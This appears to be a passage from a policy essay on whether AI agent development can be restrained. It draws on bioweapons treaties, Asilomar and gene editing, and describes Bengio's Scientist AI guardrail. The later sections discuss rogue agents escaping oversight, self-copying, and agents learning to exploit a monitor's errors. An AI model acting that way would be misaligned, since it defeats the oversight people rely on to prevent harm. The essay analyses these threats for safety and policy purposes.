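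Today the project would need about 33 megawatts, which inspectors might well notice. If the computing power needed fell sixfold each year, the project would fit within the limit of 16 unmonitored chips soon after the fourth year. Differences in computing power between countries would also matter less. After about 15 months, a country with a tenth of its rival's chips could train today's models as fast as the rival can now.

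These projections probably overstate how quickly costs would fall under a treaty. The past trend comes from thousands of researchers who shared ideas and tested them on more chips every year. A secret team would have to make most of its own discoveries. The trend also may not continue for five years, and a very small cluster might not be able to train a large model efficiently even with enough raw speed.

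The coalition could lower its thresholds every year. But to keep up with a sixfold annual fall, it would have to cut the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²² within 2.6 years and eventually monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They propose instead that governments ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification, much as they already restrict some research on nuclear and chemical weapons.

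They also worry about sudden advances. Ho and colleagues earlier estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate. If a secret project made a similar discovery, inspectors might not know that their thresholds were out of date.

A ban on research is much harder to check than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues hope it can be checked because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview these people and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors could check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to detect forbidden research, including some aimed at covert projects, but ranks them only informally.

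The Soviet programme is a discouraging precedent. Its scientists could describe work on deadly germs as defensive, because the same experiments often served both defence and attack. An AI researcher could similarly say that a new algorithm was meant to make a hospital's existing model cheaper to run. Inspectors who read the code might still be unable to tell whether the researcher hoped to train a stronger agent.

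Even so, a ban could slow progress considerably without catching everyone. Public research would stop, companies would lose their reason to invest, and a secret team would have few people to recruit. Training costs might fall less in ten years under a ban than in two years of open competition. If so, the ban would give governments more time to find secret projects and researchers more time to work on making agents safe.

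### Why a state might keep its promise

The United States gave up biological weapons partly because it thought they had little military value. A state would lose much more by giving up powerful AI agents, which could help its companies, scientists and army. The Soviet Union cheated to get a weapon that many of its own generals didn't want, so a treaty alone is unlikely to stop states from pursuing a more useful technology.

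A government might even believe that its survival depended on cheating. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of an AI race think the first country to control human-level AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. Anyone who believed this would be reluctant to trust a rival that might be hiding even a small laboratory.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could be so sure of dominating everyone else, and in 2025 they did not think countries were yet racing towards human-level AI. Talk of a race could still help to start one, just as the KGB briefings' claims about American cheating made Soviet cheating seem like self-defence.

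Scher and colleagues expect the same mistrust over AI. China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. If either became convinced that the other had a secret project, it might abandon the treaty and build superintelligence itself. Inspections would therefore have to reassure honest governments as well as catch dishonest ones. They would also have drawbacks, such as exposing commercial and military secrets, and a government could use these as an excuse to refuse inspections. Russia blocked visits to its military laboratories in the 1990s partly by demanding visits to American military laboratories overseas in return.

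Shared danger is the main reason for hope. A Soviet general could imagine spraying germs on an enemy while vaccines protected his own side. Nobody could be as confident of staying safe from an AI agent that had escaped human control. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders who understood the danger would agree to a halt, but they judged that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough.

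Public warnings about AI would be weak evidence that a government had changed its mind, because it can issue them without sacrificing anything. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons while building them. Stronger evidence would be a government that let foreign inspectors into its data centres, or gave up a training run that its army wanted.

A leader's sincerity might not be enough either. Soviet officers habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, and Yeltsin complained that his own deputies couldn't find out what was going on. He promised to dismiss the men who had run the programme but never did. A president who feared rogue AI could sign a treaty in good faith while a ministry went on building agents, so foreign inspectors would need to see inside the ministry's data centres.

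## Asilomar and He Jiankui: how far leading scientists' norms hold

Scientists sometimes give up experiments that no treaty forbids, because colleagues they respect have asked them to. This suggests an easier answer to Bengio's argument than inspecting data centres. If the leading AI laboratories refused to build powerful agents and explained why, the rest of the field might refuse too. Biologists tried to set such norms for recombinant DNA in the 1970s and for gene-edited babies more recently. Everyone seems to have obeyed the first norm, but at least one scientist has broken the second.

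### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues made recombinant DNA by joining DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause cancer in animals, and another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if bacteria carrying its genes got into people. His complaint annoyed Berg, but Berg talked to colleagues and put the work on hold, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study for MIRI on what the episode could teach people working on AI risk.

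The technique soon became much easier. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a method for joining DNA from any two organisms. The audience was excited but alarmed, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The academy turned to Berg. On 26 July 1974, he and several prominent colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking biologists to hold off on two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one was giving bacteria a type of resistance that their species lacked, and the other was linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. Biologists could still link other animal DNA to plasmids, but Berg and his colleagues asked them not to do so lightly.

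The pause would last until an international conference could assess the hazards. The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, and about 150 scientists attended, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued the guidelines in July 1976.

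According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the NIH matched each type of experiment to one of four levels of physical containment. The lowest required only ordinary good practice, while the highest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments were too dangerous to do at all.

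Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but both Grace and the National Library of Medicine report that everyone observed it. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this means only that no breach came to light. Their reports are also weak evidence about secret military work. The Soviet leadership had already approved a programme to engineer antibiotic-resistant germs, which is close to what Berg asked scientists not to do in his letter. It isn't clear whether Soviet scientists did any such experiments during the moratorium, but a letter in *Science* probably wouldn't have stopped them.

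### Why biologists complied

Biologists gave up little under the moratorium. It lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment, and they could work on something else in the meantime. Grace reports that its organisers kept the list of experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

The field was also small, and the people asking for restraint were its leaders. But James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the letter and soon changed his mind, and he and two other scientists who won Nobel prizes voted against the organisers' statement at Asilomar. Some participants later complained that the atmosphere had made people afraid to vote as they wished. Voting out of fear is a poor way to assess a risk, but the complaints suggest that the social pressure was strong.

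Biologists observed the 1974 moratorium even though nobody enforced it by withholding grants. After the Asilomar conference, the NIH could withhold grants from anyone who ignored its guidelines, so nearly all academic biologists had to follow them.

The scientists also feared the consequences of not restraining themselves. On the last night at Asilomar, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained that they and their institutions might be liable if recombinant DNA hurt anyone. Grace found that this frightened the audience and encouraged it to produce recommendations the next day. Many scientists also hoped to prevent outsiders from writing laws for them, and they succeeded. Legislators proposed controls in the 1970s, but no federal or state bill became law.

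Companies followed the NIH guidelines too, although most had no grants to lose. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, count this as part of a remarkable success. Grace found that companies were more careful than most universities because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. This gives reason to hope that AI companies will follow a norm, but the guidelines covered how to do profitable work safely and did not require companies to give it up. When biologists did give up work, in 1974, there was hardly an industry to object. Boyer co-founded Genentech, which turned the technique into a business, in 1976.

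It is hard to know whether the norm would have held if scientists had had to give up much to obey it. The danger turned out to be slight, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years. Grace doubts the episode shows that biologists would have shut down a large part of their field. Several biologists admitted they tended to see other people's experiments as risky and their own as safe. Pollack said he would probably have talked himself out of his worries if his own work had been at stake.

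### He Jiankui's gene-edited children

Long before 2018, most scientists who worked on gene editing thought nobody should yet edit an embryo that would become a child. The child could pass any mistakes on to later generations. In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, announced that he had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting and changing DNA, on embryos that became twin girls. He hoped to protect them from HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment as unethical and medically unnecessary.

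Neither the norm nor the rules prevented the births. Reuters' *Chinese court sentences 'gene-editing' scientist to three years in prison* cites the state news agency's report that He Jiankui and his collaborators forged ethical review documents. The world found out largely because he wanted it to. He gave interviews to the Associated Press and announced the births in an online video. Two days later, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*, he revealed another pregnancy. A scientist who cared less about fame might have kept the work secret for years.

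In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientist Behind First CRISPR-Modified Babies Sentenced to Three Years in Prison*, he was also fined about $430,000, two colleagues also pleaded guilty, and the court confirmed the birth of a third gene-edited child. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* reports that China then strengthened ethical review and raised the penalties for unauthorised experiments, and that its 2024 guidelines prohibit implanting edited embryos.

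Prison doesn't seem to have changed He Jiankui's mind. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he is free and still doing gene-editing research, without government support. By April 2025 he had announced a new venture to edit embryos so that people would resist diseases such as Alzheimer's.

Others want to follow him, but more openly. In August 2025 NPR (2025) reported on Manhattan Project, the first company to announce plans for gene-edited babies. Its co-founder, Cathy Tie, had been He Jiankui's partner, and said she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, which is openly hostile to such plans, the company stopped work at the end of 2025 after its founders fell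 out, and Tie launched another, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. She hopes to get around the federal prohibition by using state laws that let patients try unapproved treatments.

*Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) found that Origin Genomics was still testing its technique on cells in September 2026. As far as is publicly known, nobody has repeated He Jiankui's experiment. With help from the law, the norm has therefore lasted just over eight years since he announced that he had broken it.

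The norm may not last much longer. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes work on embryos with a newer technique that is often better than earlier CRISPR methods. If editing becomes safer, the medical objection will weaken, and people who accepted the norm only because of that objection may drop it.

The norm does have some powerful supporters. In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call in November, in response to the new start-ups. Supporting the norm is also in the companies' interest, because most of them treat patients who have already been born and would gain little from edited babies but could lose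 a lot from a scandal.

### From one breach to many actors

This case gives a very rough idea of how well a norm might work. Suppose that 100 laboratories could have edited an embryo and started a pregnancy at any time in the past ten years, and one did. The defection rate would be very low, at one in 1,000 laboratory-years, or 0.1% per laboratory per year. At that rate, the chance that any of five AI developers would defect within ten years would be about 5%. With 50 developers it would be 39%. If 10,000 people had the weights of a capable model, we should expect about ten defections every year.

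The number 100 is a guess, and we can infer little about the true rate from a single known case, especially as there could be secret cases. But the calculation shows that a norm can be very effective among a few laboratories and still fail once the technology is widely available.

The harm done by a single breach also matters. He Jiankui's experiment affected three children, and perhaps their descendants, which left time to prosecute him, rewrite the rules and argue about what to do next. Grace gives an example of why this might not work for a worse danger. Suppose organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. If the organisms cause stomach aches, there will be half as many stomach aches, but if the first one to escape destroys civilisation, the procedures will have delayed that by only about a month.

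Powerful agents could be like either case. If a rogue agent usually did limited damage before somebody stopped it, a norm that halved the number of agents would halve the damage, and people could strengthen the norm after each incident. If the first rogue agent were catastrophic, the norm would only delay the catastrophe, although a long enough delay could still be very valuable.

### The pause letter and the case against full autonomy

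In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop. Bengio and thousands of others signed it. The letter gave heritable gene editing as an example of a technology that people had successfully paused.

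No leading laboratory agreed to pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 yet, but it kept working on other things. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a new AI company, xAI, a few months later. In December Google released Gemini to compete with GPT-4.

Like Berg's letter, the 2023 letter asked for a short pause in only the riskiest work. The main difference was that Berg and his colleagues were themselves giving up the experiments they asked others to stop. Most people who signed the 2023 letter didn't run a laboratory that would have had to stop, and those who did had competitors to worry about. There was also no funder like the NIH that could cut off a laboratory's money.

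The letter was about the power of AI systems and not about whether they were agents, so it would also have paused the training of a very capable predictor. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face proposed a narrower norm in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They divide AI systems into five levels according to how much the model controls:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
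2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
3. The model chooses which tool to use and what to give it.
4. The model decides which step to take next and whether to continue.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

They then collected statements about agents from marketing, industry surveys, news articles and case studies, and considered how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that some benefits grow as people give up control, since a more autonomous assistant needs less guidance. But the risks to safety, security and privacy also grow, because a system that can write and run its own code can do things its developers didn't foresee. They concluded that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. In one of their examples, from 1980, American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles,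 and people found the mistake by checking other warning systems.

This is a reasonable argument for keeping a person in charge of missiles. It is less convincing support for the general claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit, because the paper relies on the researchers' judgement and doesn't measure what users would gain. The paper recommends clearer levels of autonomy, better human control and new ways to verify safety, but has no plan for a company that builds a fully autonomous agent anyway.

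It isn't clear which products would break this norm. Coding agents write and run new code, so they seem to belong at level 5. But the paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent that works inside a sandbox might not qualify. A company could therefore claim to respect the norm while steadily loosening the constraints. The biologists' norm was easier to follow because it was clear whether an experiment linked a virus gene to a plasmid.

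### Leading companies now sell agents

Mitchell and her colleagues noted in 2025 that technology companies had so far held back from releasing agents that could make purchases by themselves. The companies feared that an agent with access to a bank account might empty it. This small example of voluntary restraint lasted less than two years.

*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that OpenAI has opened its personal agents, called Dots, to anyone who pays $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects, and can start doing so without being asked. Meta sells a rival agent, Muse. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half.

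These products show that a norm against agents would have to begin with the leading developers reversing course. Berg gave up an experiment he hadn't yet done, whereas OpenAI would have to stop improving, or even withdraw, a product that people already pay for. The products don't show that OpenAI or Meta would break a capability ceiling, since nobody has agreed on one and a shopping agent is probably far below any sensible limit.

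Berg told Grace that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests become involved. He believed the prospect of profits later made people lose interest in banning recombinant DNA research. His advice comes too late for AI agents. The gene-therapy companies can support a moratorium on edited babies because their income comes from something else, whereas agents are becoming the main business of the companies that would have to restrain themselves.

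The leaders could still agree on a ceiling well above today's products. That would cost them only future income, and they could promote it to customers as a promise to keep the products under control. Such a ceiling would be more like the 1976 guidelines than the 1974 moratorium, and companies have a better record of following guidelines than moratoriums.

### Restraint by a few leaders for a few years

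Few companies can build the most powerful agents at any moment, so perhaps only those leaders need to abstain, and only until somebody has solved the safety problems. They could agree to build nothing above the ceiling in the meantime and use their best predictors to help with safety research. This is much easier than getting every capable actor to abstain forever. It would also cost the companies less than a complete pause, because they could go on improving their predictors and selling access to them.

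The table compares the chance that at least one participant defects under different agreements. It uses the 0.1% defection rate from the gene-edited babies example and the 2% rate used earlier for AI developers.

| Who has to abstain | For how long | Chance of a defection at 0.1% a year | Chance of a defection at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 leaders | 2 years | 0.6% | 11% |
| 5 leaders | 10 years | 5% | 64% |
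| 50 developers | 10 years | 39% | Over 99% |

Even at the higher rate, three leaders would probably keep their promise for two years, but by then they might not be the only companies that mattered. Open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, and although the followers would probably slow down without a leader to copy, they wouldn't stop. An agreement that began with three companies might soon have to include ten, and then 50.

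The safety problems might also take much longer than two years. Many biologists working with recombinant DNA had little training in handling dangerous germs, but they could borrow precautions such as airlocks and protective clothing from laboratories that already handled them. Nobody has comparable precautions for making a superintelligent agent safe, and perhaps nobody ever will. If the solution never came, restraint "until it is safe" would become permanent, and the leaders would again face the problem they had hoped to avoid.

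Some sceptics go further and argue that keeping AI a tool would fail for the same reasons as not building AI at all. Both are technically possible, but people are slower and more expensive than software, so a company that lets an agent act will usually beat one that waits for a person to approve each step. These sceptics think the competition that made laboratories ignore the pause letter would also push them from tools to agents, so it makes little sense to call a pause hopeless but expect everyone to agree to build only tools.

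This goes a bit too far, because it matters how much a company would lose by holding back. A laboratory that stopped all training would lose its lead and much of its future income, while one that sold only predictors could still make a lot of money. Some companies that refused to stop training might still agree to sell only predictors.

But restricting AI to tools has two disadvantages compared with a pause. Violations are harder to detect, because a predictor and the agent built from it can share the same weights. The restriction also creates the overhang described earlier, because the predictors keep improving and each year of restraint makes defection more rewarding. A temporary agreement to build only tools should therefore be short or also limit the predictors.

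### What the leaders control

If the leading companies did change their minds, they could do more than set a good example, because they employ many of the relatively few people who know how to train a frontier model. Researchers who refused to work on agents above the ceiling would be hard to replace. But some would leave for a company that paid them to do that work, and the others' refusal will matter less as AI systems do more of the research.

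Control over chips is the closest equivalent in AI to control over NIH grants. Several of the largest technology companies rent computing power to others, and could refuse customers who wanted to train a forbidden agent. A start-up without its own data centre would have to comply. A government or a rival with its own chips wouldn't, so such refusals would put the most pressure on the developers who were furthest behind.

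The leaders also decide what to publish. Time's *Doomsday* compares the 1974 letter with an appeal in 1939, when a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so they would lose little by doing the same. Withholding methods would slow the followers, who would have to rediscover each one themselves. It wouldn't affect anything already published, including the weights of K3.

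Standards might do more good. The leading companies could write rules for agents modeled on the NIH's containment levels, with stricter limits on money, internet access and self-copying for more capable models. These rules could spread without a law, as the NIH guidelines did among biotechnology companies, particularly if courts treated them as the ordinary standard of care. A developer that ignored them would then risk being sued for harm its agent caused. The risk of lawsuits frightened the scientists at Asilomar, and it should also frighten companies, which have more money to lose.

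The leaders have the least control over their customers. A hospital might insist on an agent that met the standards, because patients could sue the hospital. But someone who only wanted the most capable assistant could cancel a Dots subscription, install OpenClaw and connect it to a rented copy of K3. The more useful the forbidden agents were, the more customers would leave, and the more revenue the leaders would lose by keeping their promise.

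## Scientist AI: can a non-agentic system defend against other people's agents?

The leading laboratories can't stop everyone else from building AI agents, but they might be able to protect people from those who do. In 2023 a commenter on the EA Forum objected that Bengio's argument about rogue AI ignored the defenders. The commenter argued that by the time somebody can build a rogue AI, other people will have powerful AI too. To cause a catastrophe, the rogue AI would have to defeat people who have AI helping them, which should be much harder than defeating the humanity of 2023.

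The commenter also described three situations in which this reply would fail. One is that alignment is so hard that nobody can build a powerful AI they would trust to stop a rogue one. Another is that attack needs less capability than defence. In the commenter's example, AI systems with a collective IQ of 200 can destroy the world, but it takes 300 to save it. IQ scores mean little at that level, but the example shows why defenders would need more than a small lead. If AI improved by 50 points a year and the defenders were a year ahead, they would be at only 250 when the attackers reached 200, and the world would be vulnerable for another year.

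The last exception arises when careful actors hold back and careless ones don't. Suppose the top laboratories agree to stop at a certain level of capability until alignment improves, and one group ignores the agreement. The agreement has then weakened the defenders but not the attacker. So the better collective restraint works among responsible developers, the fewer strong defenders there will be when somebody breaks it.

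Another commenter doubted the defenders would be ready in time. An AI that could improve AI might advance so quickly that it would face a humanity little changed from 2023. A defender that has to be safe would also probably be more limited than a rogue AI without that constraint.

Non-agentic AI might solve part of this problem, since careful developers could make it very capable without breaking a limit on agents. Bengio calls his version Scientist AI and intends it partly to protect against dangerous agents.

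### How Scientist AI would work

In mid-2026 Scientist AI was still a design, starting with how developers label the training data. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most text would be labeled as a claim somebody made, with details such as its source and date. A much smaller amount, such as computer-checked proofs and the outputs of programs, would be labeled as fact. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, the system has to explain why they wrote it. A shared false belief is a better explanation than a flat Earth because it also fits the rest of the data.

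One part of the system, the world model, proposes theories to explain the data. In the 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues, a theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and is short:

weight of a theory ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits).

A theory that takes ten more bits to describe than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, so it must fit the data much better to reach the same weight.

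The other part, the inference machine, answers questions. To find the probability of an answer Y to a question X, it averages over the theories:

P(Y | X, data) = the sum over all theories of P(theory | data) × P(Y | X, theory).

There are far too many theories to add up, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum, and more computing power should make the approximation more accurate. The network has no memory of earlier questions, which makes it harder for a hidden goal to persist from one question to the next.

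The guardrail uses both parts to check another AI. When an agent proposes an action, the world model generates the plausible meanings of a safety rule, such as "don't harm patients". The inference machine then estimates the probability that the action would break the rule under at least one of them. If the probability is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. Bengio thinks society should set the threshold, since it depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

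### Checking one action

Suppose a hospital's agent is about to install a software update on the pumps that give patients their drugs. The world model has three explanations of what the update is. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Explanation | Weight | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an ordinary fix | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| It conflicts with older pumps | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
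| An attacker has altered it | 1% | 60% | 0.60% |

A system that accepted only the most likely explanation would estimate the chance of harm at 0.1%. The average over all three explanations is about 1.1%, and more than half of that comes from the least likely one.

If the hospital's threshold is 2%, the estimated chance of harm is below it. But the network only approximates the calculation, so it also estimates its own error. Suppose its confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 3%. The correct figure could be above 2%, so the guardrail blocks the update and alerts an engineer. She checks the supplier's digital signature and rules out tampering. The other two explanations now have weights of about 91% and 9%, and the chance of harm falls to about 0.55%. If the new interval runs from 0.2% to 1.1%, the guardrail allows the update.

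The interval covers errors in the calculation but not gaps in the data. If the training data contained almost nothing about tampered updates, even a perfect calculation might give the third explanation too little weight.

In the June 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues' guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a fixed amount. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. They rise by about 0.7 if releasing the answer raises the risk from 1% to 2%, or from one in a million to two in a million. The rule can therefore block an answer that doubles a tiny risk, which a fixed threshold of 2% would allow.

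This rule assumes that withholding the answer is the safe choice. The paper leaves other cases to a separate analysis, but defenders will face many of them. For example, if attackers already know about a flaw in the pumps, a guardrail that blocks the fix leaves the patients exposed.

### Agents without a guardrail

A guardrail constrains only the agents whose owners install it. The hospital would probably want one, but somebody who wants an agent to kill people would leave it out.

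In the earlier example, 50 actors with a 2% chance each of building a dangerous agent created a total risk of about 9.5%. Suppose 45 of them install guardrails that cut each agent's chance of causing a catastrophe from 10% to 0.1%. The total risk falls to about 1.1%. But the five who refuse are probably the most dangerous. If each of them has a 20% chance of building, the total risk is about 9.7%, and nearly all of it comes from those five.

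Even well-meaning owners might hesitate because a guardrail needs extra computing power. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent might get around it. Wiblin, the interviewer at 80,000 Hours, estimated that this would roughly double the computing needed. Bengio broadly agreed, but he thinks a guardrail could need less because it specialises in predicting harm.

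Companies that rent out models could install guardrails without asking their customers, though not on copies that people have downloaded. Potential victims could also protect themselves with a predictor. A bank might use one to check payments that strangers' agents request, and a company that makes DNA to order might check its orders the same way. These checks would also work against defectors, because defectors wouldn't control them.

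But Bengio is pessimistic about a guardrail that faces a determined opponent. He told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial contest is "hopeless", because neural networks always make some mistakes and an agent trained to find them will succeed. The bank could still make success difficult by limiting the number of attempts. If each fraudulent request has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of 100 requests will succeed, but at least one of 10,000 almost certainly will.

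### Vaccines, software and detection

A predictor can defend against other people's agents mostly in indirect ways, and Bengio and colleagues argue that even friendly superintelligent AI would not guarantee protection. In their example, a rogue AI secretly prepares a contagious and lethal virus and then releases it. A friendly AI might design a candidate vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and production would still be slow, so developing and distributing the vaccine would take months or years. Meanwhile, the rogue AI could release more viruses.

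If designing the vaccine took 30 days, and testing and making it took another 300, an AI that finished the design in one day would shorten the process by only 9%. A predictor could help more before the attack, when people could use it to design better masks, decide which factories should be ready to switch to making vaccines, or choose which viruses to study first. Some of these preparations would work against a virus that nobody had foreseen.

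A pandemic is close to the worst case for defenders, who may have to protect billions of people after the attacker has succeeded once, so the vaccine example doesn't show that attackers always have the advantage. With software, a developer can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of computers the same day. A predictor could identify likely flaws for people to fix, though many hospitals would still be slow to install the fixes.

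Predictors could also help inspectors find forbidden projects. Suppose one of the world's 500 largest data centres is secretly training an agent, and a warning system flags 99% of guilty sites but also 1% of innocent ones. It would probably flag the guilty site and about five innocent ones, so each flagged site would have only about a 17% chance of being guilty. An honest predictor would report this figure instead of just raising an alarm. That chance is high enough that a government should send inspectors, but too low to justify bombing the site.

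Scientist AI might also make laws easier to pass. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that governments avoid regulating AI because they fear falling behind other countries. If researchers demonstrated a safe, competitive system, a government could require every company to meet the same standard without giving up the economic benefits. He would still want laws, since some companies would build dangerous systems even if they could build safe ones. The demonstration would therefore mainly reduce the number of careless defectors, and would do little about malicious ones unless the new laws also made it harder for them to get chips or model weights.

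### The 2026 safety argument

An AI defender that people consulted about viruses and weapons would be dangerous if it deceived them. In June 2026 Bengio and colleagues argued that their training method would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a set limit. One such harm might be the system escaping human oversight, for example by copying itself to an outside computer.

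Their argument concerns harms that are too complicated to happen by chance. To cause one, the predictor would have to rate many dangerous actions as safe, in a coordinated pattern. Most networks with the same overall error make other mistakes, so only a small fraction of them should show this pattern. Let R be the largest such fraction at any level of error, before training begins.

Training could still favour these networks. But because the method never rewards a network for what its answers cause in the world, it has no direct reason to select networks that steer events. If training makes dangerous networks at most C times more common at each level of error, then

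chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the upper limit is 100%, which rules nothing out.

The paper uses a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how small R might be. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each. If one network in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, only one network in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000.

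The theorem doesn't assume independence, and mistakes often share a cause. A network that misunderstood what makes people vulnerable might approve all 10,000 replies, and close to one in 100 networks could have that misunderstanding. How small R is therefore depends on how often one error leads to many others, which the chatbot calculation leaves out.

Nobody can calculate R or C in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks with similar amounts of error. A search that found none would be encouraging but wouldn't prove the claim.

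Several other assumptions also need checking. Developers must label claims and facts correctly, but the paper sets out requirements for this without a finished method. The data must not have been chosen to steer the predictor towards harm, and the small risks that the guardrail approves must not add up to a large one.

The argument doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor, trick questions, or mistakes due to missing data. These gaps matter for defence because a defender faces a hostile opponent who may use a weapon nobody has seen before. If the argument is right, people can trust the predictor not to work against them, but it could still lose to a rogue agent.

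### Doubts about capability and timing

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that a laboratory using a non-agentic system will fall behind those that let their AI actively look for information, as good scientists do. It also argues that an AI can't work out what causes what without acting, because two things that occur together may both be caused by a third.

The second point is too strong. Somebody has to do the experiments, but a predictor can learn from those that people or other agents have done. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it could also learn practical skills from records of what agents did and what happened next.

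The point about active search is harder to answer. If a predictor proposes 100 experiments, each depending on the last, and waits a day for someone to approve each one, it will finish more than three months after an agent that doesn't wait. A medical researcher might accept that delay, but it could be too long for someone trying to stop a rogue agent.

Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than today's models, because systems that understand causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin asked why, if so, AI companies weren't investing more in the idea. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too busy competing to try a different method. He planned to test his prediction by training small models from scratch and retraining larger ones, then comparing them with ordinary models. It will be hard to know whether he is right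 until someone does this at a large scale.

Timing may be a bigger problem than capability. When Bengio gave the interview, his nonprofit, LawZero, had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and hoped to get hundreds of millions from governments, while the leading companies were spending hundreds of billions. LawZero planned to start with a guardrail made by retraining an existing model, which would be quicker but lose the mathematical guarantees. Bengio thought the full agentic version might take "more years than months". Open models follow the best closed ones closely, so during that time people will probably be able to download agents much stronger than today's.

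Wiblin also described why many safety researchers prefer to improve existing methods. They might think that fixing the worst problems could reduce the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, while a new approach could remove only the remaining 10 points. Bengio wants to do both, since his work would cost a fraction of what the companies spend. But this comparison is about the companies' own agents, and neither approach would make a defector's agent safer unless the defector adopted it.

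### Defenders that act

A rogue agent on a hospital's network might double its number of copies every ten minutes. A predictor could identify the infected computers, but a person would have to read its answer and disconnect them. If that took an hour, one copy would have become 64. A defending agent that acted within a minute would probably have only one copy to deal with.

Non-agentic defenders may be too slow, but people who build powerful agents to defend themselves have given up strict restraint. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a safe superintelligent agent may be necessary to protect humanity from a rogue one.

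The dilemma is less severe for some threats than for others. In a pandemic, the main delays come from trials and factories, so an agent that didn't wait for human approval would save little time. In a cyberattack, human approval may be the main delay. Even then, a hospital might need only an agent that could disconnect infected computers and do nothing else, which could stay below a capability ceiling. But a superintelligent attacker might find a way around that agent, and a defender that could keep up would probably have to be above the ceiling too.

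The agent that Bengio hopes to build from his predictor might be such a defender. If developers trained it separately from its guardrail, it might learn which dangerous actions the guardrail wrongly approves. Bengio would therefore train them together as one network and keep the agent from exploiting cases where the guardrail is uncertain. He told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics would guarantee the agent's safety. But the June paper by Bengio and colleagues leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work.

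If somebody completed that proof, the agent would be acceptable under the version of restraint that lets developers exceed the ceiling once they have shown that doing so is safe. Until then, a developer that builds such an agent is a defector, even if it only wants to protect people. As with other well-meaning defectors, the most overconfident developer would probably build one first.

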